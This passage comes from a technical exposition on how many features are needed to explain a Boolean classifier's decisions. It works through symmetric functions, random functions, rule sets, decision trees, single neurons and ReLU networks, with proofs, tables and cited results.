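If d is odd, its last binary digit is 1, so only odd counts can give the output 1. The count d gives 1, while d − 1 and d + 1 are even and give 0. The count d is therefore a run of length 1, and explaining any instance with exactly d features equal to 1 requires all n features. So C(f) = n for every odd degree.

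For even d, write d = hD, where h is the largest power of two that divides d and D is odd. The final binary digits of d are zeros, so the output stays constant on each block of h consecutive counts: 0 to h − 1, then h to 2h − 1, and so on. Block number t has the output 1 exactly when every 1-digit of D is also a 1-digit of t. This requires t to be odd, so two neighbouring blocks never both have the output 1. Every run of 1s therefore has length h, except possibly at the end, where the list of counts stops at n and may cut a block short. Write n = hq + u with u smaller than h, so the final block contains u + 1 counts. Then there are two cases:

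- If the 1-digits of D all appear in q, or all appear in q − 1, the final block differs from the one before it. It is then a run of length u + 1, and C(f) = n − u.
- Otherwise the final two blocks both have the output 0 and merge. The shortest run has length h, and C(f) = n − h + 1.

For degree 6, h = 2 and D = 3.

| n | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
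| C(f) | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 |

With eight features, the instance that needs all eight has every feature equal to 1. It contains 28 groups of six features, an even number, so the output is 0. Turning off any one feature leaves seven groups, an odd number, so the output becomes 1. With nine features all equal to 1, there are 84 groups, and turning off any one feature leaves 28. Both numbers are even, so the output stays the same and the instance is not fully sensitive. Zhang and Li show that for degrees like this one, the shortfall n − C(f) repeats with a fixed period, here every eight values of n.

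C(f) is always at least n − h + 1, so it can fall far below n only if d is divisible by a large power of two. With 100 features, C(f) is 100 for degree 51, 99 for degree 50 and 64 for degree 64. The degree-64 function is the rule "at least 64 of 100", because the binomial coefficient is odd for every count from 64 to 100. Similarly, the degree-4 function on seven features is the majority rule, although its definition closely resembles that of parity.

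### Features arranged in a ring

A weaker kind of symmetry also leads to explanations that need all or nearly all the features. A function is rotation symmetric if its features can be arranged in a ring so that rotating their values around the ring never changes the output. Such functions are used in cryptography. A common way to build one is to choose a pattern of d positions, where d is called the degree, and multiply the features at those positions. We then do the same for every rotation of the pattern, keep each distinct product once, and output 1 if an odd number of the products equal 1.

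Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Sensitivity of Rotation Symmetric Boolean Functions via Binary Necklaces* that every such function of odd degree d is fully sensitive at the instance where every feature is 1. All the products equal 1 there, and turning off a feature turns off exactly the products that contain it. By symmetry, every feature lies in the same number of products. That number is d/h, where h is the number of rotations that map the pattern onto itself, including the one that moves nothing. This whole number is odd because d is odd. Turning off any one feature therefore removes an odd number of 1s and reverses the output, so C(f) = n.

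Degree 2 is less uniform. Its products join pairs of features a distance k apart on the ring of n features. The six-feature function from the previous section, which needed an explanation of length 5, is the case n = 6 and k = 1. Unless k = n/2, joining features that are k apart splits the ring into g smaller rings of length m = n/g, where g is the greatest common divisor of n and k. As in the six-feature example, flipping a feature changes the output exactly when its two neighbours in its smaller ring differ. In a fully sensitive instance, every feature's two neighbours must differ, so the values in each smaller ring must repeat the pattern 1, 1, 0, 0, which is possible only if 4 divides m.

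If 4 does not divide m, every smaller ring contains at least one feature that does not alter the output when flipped. No product joins features from different smaller rings, so an explanation can omit one such feature from each of them, and C(f) is at most n − g. Li and Zhang construct instances that reach this bound. When k = n/2, each feature lies in just one product, and the all-ones instance needs all n features. With 12 features the results are:

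| Distance k | Smaller rings | s(f) | C(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | one of length 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | two of length 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | three of length 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | four of length 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | six separate pairs | 12 | 12 |

The row for k = 4 has the shortest explanations because the three products in each ring of length 3 combine to give the majority of that ring's features. The output is then the parity of four majorities, so an explanation must establish all four, and each takes two features to establish.

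Li and Zhang also settle the case where each product joins four consecutive features. For n from 6 to 12, C(f) is 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 10 and 12, and the shortfall n − C(f) repeats every six values of n. When n is a multiple of six, the pattern 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 repeated around the ring is fully sensitive, because each 1 belongs to exactly one group of four consecutive 1s and changing either 0 to 1 completes exactly one new group.

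For other values of n, part of the proof relies on a computer. An explanation can omit two features only if flipping either one, or both, leaves the output unchanged. Li and Zhang show that when n is at least 10, any three features that can each be flipped alone without changing the output include two that an explanation can omit together. In the hard cases, where the three features lie close together, a program checks all 1,024 settings of a stretch of ten features.

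For products of d consecutive features, with d even and greater than four, C(f) is not known in general. If n is a multiple of d + 2, a repeated pattern of d 1s and two 0s is fully sensitive, so C(f) = n. In other cases, Li and Zhang give an exact formula for block sensitivity, which is a lower bound on C(f), when n is large enough. For example, with d = 10 and n = 1,001, the lower bound is 998 and their general upper bound is 999. Whether C(f) always equals the block sensitivity when n is large is an open question.

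Rotation symmetry does not by itself make explanations long. Li and Zhang also study the function that outputs 1 if the ring contains at least r consecutive 1s. For r of at least 2, its sensitivity is r over the instances with output 1 and 2n/(r + 1), rounded down, over those with output 0. Because the function is monotone, these are also the worst-case explanation sizes. For example, if an alarm sounds when nine neighbouring sensors on a ring of 100 are on, explaining the alarm takes nine readings. The longest explanation for the alarm staying silent is needed when every fifth sensor is off and the rest are on. It must include all 20 "off" readings, because turning on any one of those sensors would join two runs of four "on" sensors into a run of nine.

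### A function drawn at random

Long explanations do not require the regular structure that all the functions so far have. Suppose we choose the decision for each of the 2ⁿ instances by tossing a fair coin. An instance is fully sensitive if all n of its neighbours have the opposite decision, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The expected number of fully sensitive instances is therefore exactly 1 for every n.

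This number follows from a formula for maximal constant subcubes. A subcube is the set of instances that agree on some features while the remaining k features vary freely. It is maximal for the output 1 if f equals 1 throughout it and no larger subcube with this property contains it, so maximal subcubes correspond to prime implicants. Aslanyan, Arsenyan and colleagues (2024), in *RDNF Oriented Analytics to Random Boolean Functions*, give the expected number of maximal subcubes with k free features. For fair coin tosses it is

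(n choose k) · 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where p = 2 to the power −2ᵏ.

For k = 0 this equals ½, the expected number of fully sensitive instances with output 1. By symmetry, those with output 0 contribute another ½. According to Aslanyan and colleagues, the formula comes from early research on DNFs, where it was used to estimate how many prime implicants a typical function has.

Although the expected number of fully sensitive instances is 1, there may be none. We can find the probability that at least one exists by combining f with parity, as in the argument from Huang's theorem. Let h(x) be 1 if f(x) differs from the parity of x, and 0 otherwise. An instance x is fully sensitive exactly when h takes the same value at x and at all n neighbours. Since f is uniformly random, so is h.

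The neighbourhoods of two instances overlap only if the instances differ in at most two features. Otherwise the two are fully sensitive independently of each other. The expected number of ordered pairs of distinct fully sensitive instances works out as

1 + (n + n(n − 1)/2 − 1)/2ⁿ.

This is about 1.05 for n = 10 and 1.0002 for n = 20. The corresponding numbers for triples, quadruples and so on also tend to 1, because the proportion of groups with any overlapping neighbourhoods shrinks rapidly as n grows. Two overlapping neighbourhoods share at most two instances, so for groups of a fixed size, overlap raises the probability by at most a constant factor.

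The Poisson distribution with mean 1 has these values. The number of fully sensitive instances therefore approaches that distribution, by a standard convergence test that *Connectivity Threshold for random subgraphs of the Hamming graph* (2015) applies to isolated points in a random graph. The probability that there are no such instances tends to 1/e, so the probability that some instance needs all n features tends to 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent. *Exploring connectivity of random subgraphs of a graph* (2010) finds the same limit of 1/e for the probability that a random graph on a cube with three values per coordinate has no isolated points.

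We can check the case n = 2 by hand. Of the 16 functions of two features, parity and its negation have four fully sensitive instances each. Another eight, AND and OR with any choice of features negated, have one each. The total is 16 fully sensitive instances, an average of one per function. Ten of the 16 functions (62.5 percent) have at least one.

If no instance of a large random function f needs all n features, some instance almost certainly needs n − 1. On average, n instances have exactly one feature for which changing it alone leaves the decision the same. These instances occur nearly independently when n is large, so the chance that there are none tends to zero. The worst case C(f) is therefore n about 63 percent of the time and n − 1 nearly all the rest.

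Most decisions of a random function also need nearly all the features. An instance x has a sufficient set of n − k features exactly when it lies in a constant subcube with k free features. There are "n choose k" subcubes of this size through x. Each contains 2ᵏ − 1 instances besides x, and all of them must have the same decision as x. The expected number of constant ones is therefore

(n choose k) · 2 to the power −(2ᵏ − 1).

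| Features in the sufficient set (n = 100) | Free features k | Expected constant subcubes through a given instance | Expected constant subcubes in the whole function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 4 | 120 | 9.5 × 10³⁰ |
| 95 | 5 | 0.035 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 94 | 6 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 93 | 7 | 9.4 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.93 |
| 92 | 8 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁸ |

The probability that an instance has any such subcube is at most the expected number, so at most 3.5 percent of decisions are expected to have an explanation with 95 features or fewer. Most need exactly 96. Comparing the square of the mean number of subcubes with the mean of the square shows that at least 82 percent of instances are expected to have a sufficient set of 96 features. The mean of 120 alone does not prove this, because a few instances might have most of the subcubes.

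The last column of the table covers the easiest decisions. A random function of 100 features almost certainly has no explanation with only 92 features, so all of its roughly 10³⁰ decisions need at least 93. Aslanyan and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the probability that a maximal subcube has more than ⌈log₂ n⌉ free features tends to zero. For n = 100, this limit is seven. *On the Complexity of Hazard-Free Formulas* (2024) also uses the fact that a random function is unlikely to be constant on any large subcube, in order to study a type of logic circuit.

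A typical abductive explanation is slightly longer than the shortest one. For n = 100, the formula for maximal subcubes implies that about 93 percent of prime implicants are expected to have 97 conditions, and most of the others 96.

### Why learned classifiers are not random functions

These estimates describe a typical function out of all possible functions, and a trained classifier is not typical, partly because of its size. *On the Complexity of Hazard-Free Formulas* cites the classical result that almost all functions of n features require a formula of size close to 2ⁿ/log₂ n or more. For 100 features, that is about 2 × 10²⁹. A network with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, while a table of a random function's decisions takes up about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Networks of that size can therefore compute only a tiny fraction of the possible functions.

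Another reason is that nobody can learn a random function from examples. The coin tosses are independent, so even after seeing a million decisions, you have only a 50% chance of predicting the next one. A classifier can predict new cases better than chance only if the rule behind them relates the decisions on different instances. At a typical instance of a random function with 100 features, changing a single feature would reverse the decision for about 50 of them.

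A small or learnable classifier may still have no short explanations. Parity on 100 features needs only 99 two-input logic gates, and a modest neural network can compute it. Someone who knows that the rule is a parity over some subset of the features can find that subset from enough examples by solving linear equations modulo 2. But if the rule uses all 100 features, an explanation of any of its decisions must mention all 100.

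## Rule sets, decision trees and single neurons

Organisations that must justify their decisions often choose rule sets, small decision trees or linear models, because a person can read the whole model. Even so, some of these models' decisions can take many features to explain. The number depends on the form of the model, and often on whether the decision is yes or no. We write C₁(f) for the largest C(f,x) over the instances that get a yes, and C₀(f) for the largest over those that get a no, so C(f) is the larger of the two.

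### Rule sets

A rule set is a DNF whose terms are called rules, so it outputs yes if at least one rule holds. Its width w is the number of conditions in its longest rule. For a yes, the features in any rule that holds are sufficient, so C₁(f) ≤ w. For a no, every rule has a failed condition, and the features in one failed condition per rule are sufficient because they keep every rule from holding. So C₀(f) ≤ m, where m is the number of rules.

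Both bounds are exact when every rule has w conditions and no two rules share a feature. If an instance meets every condition of one rule and no condition of any other, changing any one of that rule's w features gives a no, so the explanation needs all w. If an instance gets a no, the failed conditions of each rule form a counterfactual set. These m sets do not overlap, so an explanation needs at least m features.

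Suppose a bank's payment monitor has 50 rules of this kind with three conditions each. Explaining why the monitor blocked a payment takes at most three features, but explaining why it let one through always takes 50, one for each rule that might have blocked it. Shortening the rules does not reduce that number, and adding rules increases it.

When rules share features, the explanation for a no can be much shorter. The loan rule from the first section has ten rules when written as a rule set, but three failures explain any refusal because each failure breaks six of the rules.

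### Decision trees and their paths

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and the result of each test determines which feature it tests next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the decision. Any instance with the same values on the tested features follows the same path and gets the same decision, so the features on the path are a sufficient set. C(f) is therefore at most the depth of the tree, the length of its longest path.

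The path through a decision tree can be far longer than a sufficient explanation needs to be, though people often present it as the explanation. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives the example of a function whose n features come in pairs and whose output is yes if both features of some pair are 1. A natural tree tests the first feature of a pair, tests its partner if the first is 1, and moves on to the next pair as soon as it finds a 0. For the instance 1, 0, 1, 0, …, 1, 1, the path goes through all n features, although the last two alone guarantee the yes. Izza and colleagues trained standard learning programs on all 16 instances for n = 4, and the programs produced this tree.

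A better learning program cannot always avoid such paths. The same three researchers prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) that every tree for OR has a path with all n features where one feature would be enough. Whichever feature the tree tests first, a 1 settles the decision and a 0 leaves an OR of the remaining features, so after n − 1 zeros the tree must still test the last feature. If that feature is 1, the path has n features, but the single 1 explains the yes. No function can have a larger gap, since a path has at most n features and explaining any decision of a non-constant function takes at least one.

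In the worst case, the shortest sufficient explanation can still be as long as the tree is deep. Explaining a no from OR takes all n features, which is the depth of its tree. But in the function with pairs, every explanation of a no takes n/2 features and every yes takes two, although the tree has depth n.

Redundant paths are also common in trees that people use as examples of interpretable models. Izza and colleagues trained a tree on a small textbook dataset about whether to play tennis. On a humid, overcast day, the tree tests humidity and then outlook, but "overcast" alone guarantees the decision to play. In some trees they trained on public datasets, redundant paths covered up to 98 percent of all possible instances. They counted every combination of feature values equally, so the share among real cases could be quite different.

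In their later paper, Izza and colleagues examined published trees built by programs that search for the best possible small tree. Between 55 and 75 percent of the paths in these trees included redundant features. One path tested five features when two were enough. In trees for more complex datasets, the redundant features sometimes outnumbered those in the explanation by more than seven to one.

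Removing redundant features from a path gives an abductive explanation, but not always a shortest one. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) uses a tree that identifies Cattleya orchids by four features. For a plant that has all four, the path tests all of them. Two are enough, namely fragrant flowers and sympodial growth, in which each new shoot grows from the base of an older one. But if we drop fragrance first, we have to keep the other three features, which are sympodial growth, large flowers and one or two leaves.

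A shortest explanation may even use features that the path never tests. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a job and a deposit. A decision tree for this rule tests job and deposit first, and tests for a guarantor only if one of them is missing. For an applicant with all three, the path gives the job and the deposit as the explanation, and dropping either would make it insufficient. But the guarantor alone is enough for approval, so it is a shorter explanation.

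Audemard and colleagues counted 482,185,073,664 abductive explanations for a decision tree's decision on one image of a handwritten digit, and some of them differed from one another on many pixels. The path through the tree shows only how it reached its decision.

### Single neurons

A single neuron gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are 1, and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold t. A logistic regression with a fixed cut-off decides in the same way. Mathematicians call such a function a threshold function or a halfspace, and *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (Anthony, 2026) uses both terms.

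Neurons cannot have short explanations for all their decisions unless they have few relevant features, meaning features that change the decision on at least one instance. If a neuron has n relevant features, then

C(f) ≥ (n + 1)/2.

To prove this, we first make all the weights positive. If a feature has a negative weight, we swap the meanings of its 0 and 1 and adjust the threshold to match. This doesn't change any decision or the size of any explanation. A feature with weight zero is never relevant, so we can leave it out.

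Let v be the smallest weight. The feature with this weight is relevant, so there is an instance x where the feature is 1 and the decision is yes, but changing the feature to 0 gives an instance y where the decision is no. The total is at least t at x and below t at y.

Turning off any feature that is 1 in x lowers the total by at least v, which brings it below t. Each of these features can therefore change the decision alone, so an explanation of x must include them all. Together they are sufficient, because turning on other features only raises the total. So C(f,x) is the number of 1s in x. Similarly, turning on any feature that is 0 in y raises the total by at least v and changes the decision to yes, so C(f,y) is the number of 0s in y.

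Every feature other than the lightest has the same value in x and y, so it counts once, either as a 1 in x or as a 0 in y. The lightest feature counts twice. Therefore

C(f,x) + C(f,y) = n + 1,

and at least one of the two explanations has (n + 1)/2 features or more.

One example is a neuron with weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and threshold 8. When the features with weights 5 and 2 are on and those with weights 4 and 3 are off, the total is 7, so the lightest feature decides the outcome. If it is on, the total is 8 and the decision is yes. The explanation must then include all three features that are on, because without any one of them the total could fall below 8. If the lightest feature is off, the decision is no, and the explanation consists of the three features that are off, with weights 4, 3 and 1, because turning on any of them would raise the total to at least 8. The lengths of the two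 explanations add up to six, one more than the number of features. No decision of this neuron needs more than three features, so the neuron attains the bound.

Majority on an odd number of features also attains the bound, while the longest explanation for AND has length n, the other extreme. The table gives the lengths of the longest explanations for several neurons.

| Neuron | Relevant features | C₁(f) | C₀(f) |
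|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1; threshold 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Majority | 101 | 51 | 51 |
| AND | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| One weight of 1,000, 999 weights of 1; threshold 1,250 | 1,000 | 251 | 750 |
| One weight of 195, 98 weights of 2, one weight of 1; threshold 197 | 100 | 99 | 98 |

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* gives an example similar to the neuron with 1,000 features, in which explaining a yes takes the heavy first feature and any 250 of the light ones. A no needs a much longer explanation when the heavy feature is on. It must include at least 750 light features that are off, because 250 light features that are on would reach the threshold.

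The last row comes from a family of functions in *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (Lozin, Razgon and colleagues, 2018). In this family, explaining either a yes or a no can require nearly all the features. If the heaviest feature is off and the other 99 are on, the total is exactly 197 and the yes depends on all 99. If the heaviest is on and the 98 features of weight 2 are off, turning on any of the 98 gives a yes, so the no depends on all 98 being off. These two instances are not neighbours, so the lengths of their explanations can add up to more than n + 1.

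Every relevant feature counts fully toward the bound, however small its weight. A feature with weight v is relevant if some combination of the others gives a total that is below the threshold by at most v. With 99 other features there are about 6 × 10²⁹ combinations, so even a feature with a very small weight is often relevant. Setting small weights to zero can therefore shorten the worst-case explanation considerably, but it also changes some decisions.

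The proof uses borderline instances, whose totals lie within the smallest weight of the threshold. Clearer cases can have much shorter explanations. In the neuron with threshold 8, an instance with all five features on has a total of 15, and the features with weights 5 and 3 are enough to explain it. Sorting a neuron's features by weight makes it easy to find a shortest explanation.

### Decision lists and votes

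A decision list runs through its tests in order and gives the output attached to the first one that succeeds, or a default output if none does. Suppose a lender uses this list:

1. If the applicant has an unpaid debt, refuse.
2. If their savings exceed the loan, approve.
3. If they have no job, refuse.
4. If they have a guarantor, approve.
5. If they moved house in the past year, refuse.
6. Otherwise, approve.

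An applicant for whom all five tests fail is approved. Three of the five features are enough to explain the approval: no unpaid debt, a job, and no recent move. The explanation can leave out savings and a guarantor because they could only have led to an approval earlier in the list. For an applicant who has recently moved and for whom the first four tests fail, explaining the refusal also needs three features: the move, the lack of sufficient savings, and the lack of a guarantor.

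In general, suppose a list tests n different features and r of the tests give the output opposite to the default. We may assume that the last test is one of these, since otherwise it would make no difference. If every test fails, the explanation must show that those r tests fail, and needs nothing else. If only the last test succeeds, the explanation must include it and the n − r tests that would have given the default output. The two lengths are r and n − r + 1, which again add up to n + 1. No other decision needs more than the length for its output, so

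C(f) = max(r, n − r + 1).

This is smallest, about half of n, when the two outputs are equally common, and it equals n when all the tests give the same output. Biologists call these functions nested canalyzing functions and use them to model gene networks. *Sensitivity and block sensitivity of nested canalyzing function* (Li and Adeyeye, 2012) proves that their sensitivity lies between (n + 1)/2 and n, using two quantities that add up to n + 1. *Certificate Complexity and Symmetry of Nested Canalizing Functions* (Li, Ingram and Zhang, 2021) gives exact formulas for C₀(f) and C₁(f), which agree with this count.

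The lower bound for lists is a special case of the bound for neurons, because a neuron's weights can reproduce the order of a list's tests. We give the five tests in the lender's list the weights −16, +8, −4, +2 and −1, negative for a refusal and positive for an approval. We then add the weights of the tests that succeed. Each weight is larger in size than all the later ones together, so the first successful test determines the sign of the total. The lender approves exactly when the total is at least zero.

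A decision made by a vote among simple models can also need a long explanation. Suppose 101 trees each test a different feature and cast one vote, and the majority decides. One feature explains any single tree's vote, but explaining any decision of the ensemble takes 51, because the ensemble computes the majority function on 101 features. If the votes have different weights, as they do in boosting, the ensemble is still a neuron, and some decision needs at least 51 features as long as all 101 are relevant.

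Deeper trees have a simple upper bound. To explain the decision of T trees, with T odd, we can fix the features on the paths of any (T + 1)/2 trees that voted for it. If each tree has depth at most d, the explanation has at most d(T + 1)/2 features, which is 306 for 101 trees of depth 6. The shortest explanation may be much smaller, since the trees may test the same features and some features on each path may be redundant.

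### Many relevant features, short explanations

A classifier can have short explanations for every decision even if it has many relevant features. The address function from the first section, also called a multiplexer, is an example. With 10 address features and 1,024 data features, it has 1,034 relevant features, but the 10 address features and the data feature they point to always explain the output.

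No decision has an explanation shorter than these 11 features. If an explanation fixes only j address features, the address can still point to 2¹⁰⁻ʲ data features, and the explanation must fix all of them, so it has at least j + 2¹⁰⁻ʲ features, which is never less than 11. By contrast, a neuron with 1,034 relevant features makes some decision that takes at least 518 features to explain.

The multiplexer has a decision tree of depth 11, which tests the ten address features and then one data feature. Every path in this tree is already a shortest explanation. We can also write the multiplexer as a set of 1,024 rules, one for each address, with 11 conditions each. Explaining a no takes only 11 features instead of 1,024, because reading one address feature rules out half of the rules.

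A tree of depth 11 can have up to 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 relevant features, if it tests a different one at each node. Other functions can have still more relevant features for the same explanation size, but there is a limit. Wellens (2020), in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures*, proves that a function with n relevant features satisfies n ≤ ½ · 4^C(f), or equivalently

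C(f) ≥ ½ · log₂(2n).

A classifier with a million relevant features therefore makes some decision that needs at least 11 of them.

To prove this, Wellens gives each relevant feature i a share equal to 2^(−c(i)), where c(i) is the largest value of C(f,x) + C(f,y) over all pairs of instances x and y that differ only in feature i and get different decisions. Since c(i) is at most 2C(f), every share is at least 1/4^C(f). If the shares add up to at most ½, there are at most ½ · 4^C(f) relevant features.

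The proof that they do starts by fixing another feature j at 0 or 1 with equal probability. On average, this does not reduce the share of i. Fixing a feature cannot make explanations longer, so the share does not fall if i stays relevant for both values of j. Suppose instead that i is relevant only when j = 1. Then x and y get different decisions when j = 1 but the same decision when j = 0, so changing j alters the decision at exactly one of them. The explanation of that instance includes j and becomes at least one feature shorter once we fix j. The share of i therefore at least doubles when j = 1, which makes up for its loss when j = 0.

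Let H be a smallest set among the sufficient sets of all instances, and let h be its size. Every explanation has at least h features, so c(i) is at least 2h for every i. The features in H have a total share of at most h/4ʰ, which is at most ½ · 2⁻ʰ. To bound the total share of the features outside H, we fix the values of the features in H at random. With probability at least 2⁻ʰ, the function becomes constant and every share is zero. Otherwise a function with fewer features remains, and by induction its shares add up to at most ½. The total for f is therefore at most ½ · 2⁻ʰ + ½ · (1 − 2⁻ʰ) = ½.

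This bound is nearly the best possible, even for monotone functions. According to *On the Sensitivity Conjecture for Disjunctive Normal Forms* (2016), a monotone function due to Wegener has sensitivity ½ log n + ¼ log log n plus a constant. For monotone functions, C(f) equals the sensitivity, so this function's explanations are only slightly longer than the minimum.

A neuron is also monotone once its weights are positive, but it cannot have such short explanations because of the pairs of instances used in the neuron proof. Lozin and colleagues study similar pairs in all monotone functions. The first instance is classified as yes, but turning off any feature that is on would change the answer to no. The second is classified as no, but turning on any feature that is off would change the answer to yes. Some feature i is on in the first and off in the second, and every other feature that is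 on in the first is also on in the second. The lengths of the two explanations add up to n + 1, minus the number of features other than i on which the instances differ. In a neuron, the feature with the smallest weight always gives a pair with no other differences. In other monotone functions, the instances in every such pair may differ on many features, so both explanations can be short.

### From short explanations to shallow trees

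A decision tree of depth d explains every decision with at most d features. There is also a result in the other direction. Let D(f) be the smallest depth of any decision tree that computes f. Then

D(f) ≤ C₀(f) · C₁(f).

If every decision a classifier makes has an explanation with at most k features, then some decision tree of depth at most k² computes the classifier. So if no tree of depth at most 400 can compute it, at least one decision needs 21 or more features to explain.

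The proof describes how to read an instance one feature at a time. While the values read so far allow both decisions, we choose any instance y that agrees with them and gets a yes. We then read all the features in a shortest explanation of y, and repeat. We read at most C₁(f) features in each round.

After C₀(f) rounds, the decision must be settled. If it were not, some instance z that gets a no would agree with everything read so far. Let T be a shortest explanation of z, which has at most C₀(f) features. In each round, T and the explanation of y shared a feature on which y and z differ, since otherwise some instance would match both explanations and get both decisions. We had not read this feature in an earlier round, because y and z both agreed with all the values read by then. So we read a new feature of T in each round, and had read all of T after C₀(f) rounds. Its values guarantee a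 no, so the decision was settled after all, which is a contradiction.

The procedure chooses what to read next using only the values it has read so far, so it is a decision tree. It reads at most C₀(f) · C₁(f) features.

For the multiplexer, the bound is 121, although depth 11 is enough. Rule sets with m disjoint rules of width w attain the bound. They have C₁(f) = w and C₀(f) = m, and every tree for them has a path through all mw features. To find such a path, we answer each test with "condition met", unless it is the last untested condition of its rule, in which case we answer "not met". Each rule stays undecided until its last condition is tested, so the decision stays open until the final test. The function with pairs in the first paper by Izza and colleagues is the case w = 2, so every tree for it has a path through all n features.

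A shallow tree can still be far too large to read. Suppose a rule set has ten disjoint rules with ten conditions each, or 100 conditions in total. Its decisions have explanations of at most ten features, and the corresponding tree has depth 100. If the tree tests the rules one after another and leaves a rule at its first failed condition, it has 11,111,111,111 leaves.

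## Neural networks with hidden layers

A single neuron with n relevant features always makes some decision that takes at least (n + 1)/2 of them to explain. Only AND and OR, with any choice of features negated, have a decision that takes all n to explain, and each has only one such instance. Neither restriction applies to networks with hidden layers.

A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs relu of the total, where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The final unit outputs yes if its weighted total is at least zero. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines networks this way. Trained networks usually turn the final total into a probability, but the decision depends only on whether the total reaches a cut-off.

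### Two hidden units

A network with a single hidden unit can compute only what a single neuron can. The hidden unit's output never falls as its weighted sum rises, so the decision still depends only on which side of a threshold that sum lies on.

Two hidden units are enough to make the longest possible explanations common. Let s be the number of features that are on, let n be even, and let the network output yes when

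½ − relu(s − n/2) − relu(n/2 − s) ≥ 0.

If exactly half the features are on, both units output 0 and the total is ½. Otherwise, one of the units outputs at least 1 and the total is at most −½. The network therefore detects whether exactly half the features are on.

With n = 100, about 10²⁹ of the 1.27 × 10³⁰ instances (8 percent) have exactly 50 features on. These instances are fully sensitive, so each needs all 100 features. The other possible numbers of on features form two runs of length 50, from 0 to 49 and from 51 to 100. By the formula for symmetric functions, each instance in these runs needs 51 features. The average over all instances is about 55.

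### Parity, in one layer or in several

For parity, every instance needs all n features, and one hidden layer of n units can compute it. The units are relu(s), relu(s − 1), and so on up to relu(s − n + 1), and the final unit combines them as

p(s) = relu(s) − 2relu(s − 1) + 2relu(s − 2) − 2relu(s − 3) + …

For s from 0 to 3, the units after relu(s − 2) all output 0, which leaves three terms:

| s | relu(s) | −2relu(s − 1) | +2relu(s − 2) | p(s) |
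|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 | 1 |

The pattern continues because p rises by 1 between 0 and 1, and each further unit reverses the slope of p. The network outputs yes when p(s) − ½ ≥ 0. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that n units suffice, and adds that the same network can compute parity on fewer features if we set the weights of the surplus units to zero.

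A single layer whose units all depend on s alone cannot do much better. With k units, the final total as a function of s has at most k bends, and so at most k + 1 straight pieces. Each piece crosses the cut-off at most once, and parity requires n crossings, so k is at least n − 1.

Depth reduces the number of units sharply. Suppose s lies between 0 and 2c, where c is a whole number. Two units can fold this range in half:

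relu(s) − 2relu(s − c) = the smaller of s and 2c − s.

The result lies between 0 and c, and it has the same parity as s because 2c is even. If the initial range is 0 to a power of two, repeated folding ends with 0 when the count is even and 1 when it is odd.

For 100 features, we can start from the range 0 to 128, which takes seven folds. A count of 77 becomes 51, 13, 13, 3, 3, 1 and 1, and the final 1 means the count is odd. The network has seven layers of two units each, or 14 units instead of 100. For a million features, 20 layers and 40 units are enough.

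The fold is a standard tool in the theory of deep networks. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) writes it as relu(2x) − relu(4x − 2) for x between 0 and 1, and shows that n repetitions produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ⁻¹ spikes. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) credits Telgarsky with describing it as a mirror that maps each half of the interval onto the whole. *Deep Network Approximation in Terms of Intrinsic Parameters* (2021) uses layers of two units to separate even numbers from odd ones.

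### Networks can imitate any circuit

Barceló and colleagues prove a lemma that covers far more than parity: given any Boolean circuit, one can build a network that computes the same function, in time polynomial in the size of the circuit. The proof replaces each logic gate with relu units:

- NOT x becomes relu(1 − x).
- AND of k inputs becomes relu(x₁ + … + xₖ − (k − 1)), which is 1 if all the inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.
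- OR becomes a combination of NOT and AND.

Where a wire skips a layer, a unit that computes relu(x) carries its value forward unchanged. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, extend the method to circuits that do arithmetic on a digital computer and show that the number of units grows with the number of gates.

According to *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), a network with l hidden layers of width n + 2ⁿ⁻¹/l + 1 can compute any Boolean function of n features. For ten features, that means one layer of 523 units or four layers of 139 units each.

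The architecture alone therefore gives no worst-case bound below n. Any larger network can contain the two-unit network, since we can set the surplus weights to zero and pass values through the extra layers. Whether a classifier on 100 features has one layer or 12, the shortest sufficient explanation of a decision could still need all 100 features.

The length of explanations in a network depends on the weights, and the architecture alone does not force explanations to be long. A rule set with m rules fits into one hidden layer of m units, where each unit computes the AND of one rule's conditions. The multiplexer with 1,034 relevant features becomes a network with 1,024 hidden units, and every decision still has an explanation of 11 features.

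### What would keep explanations short

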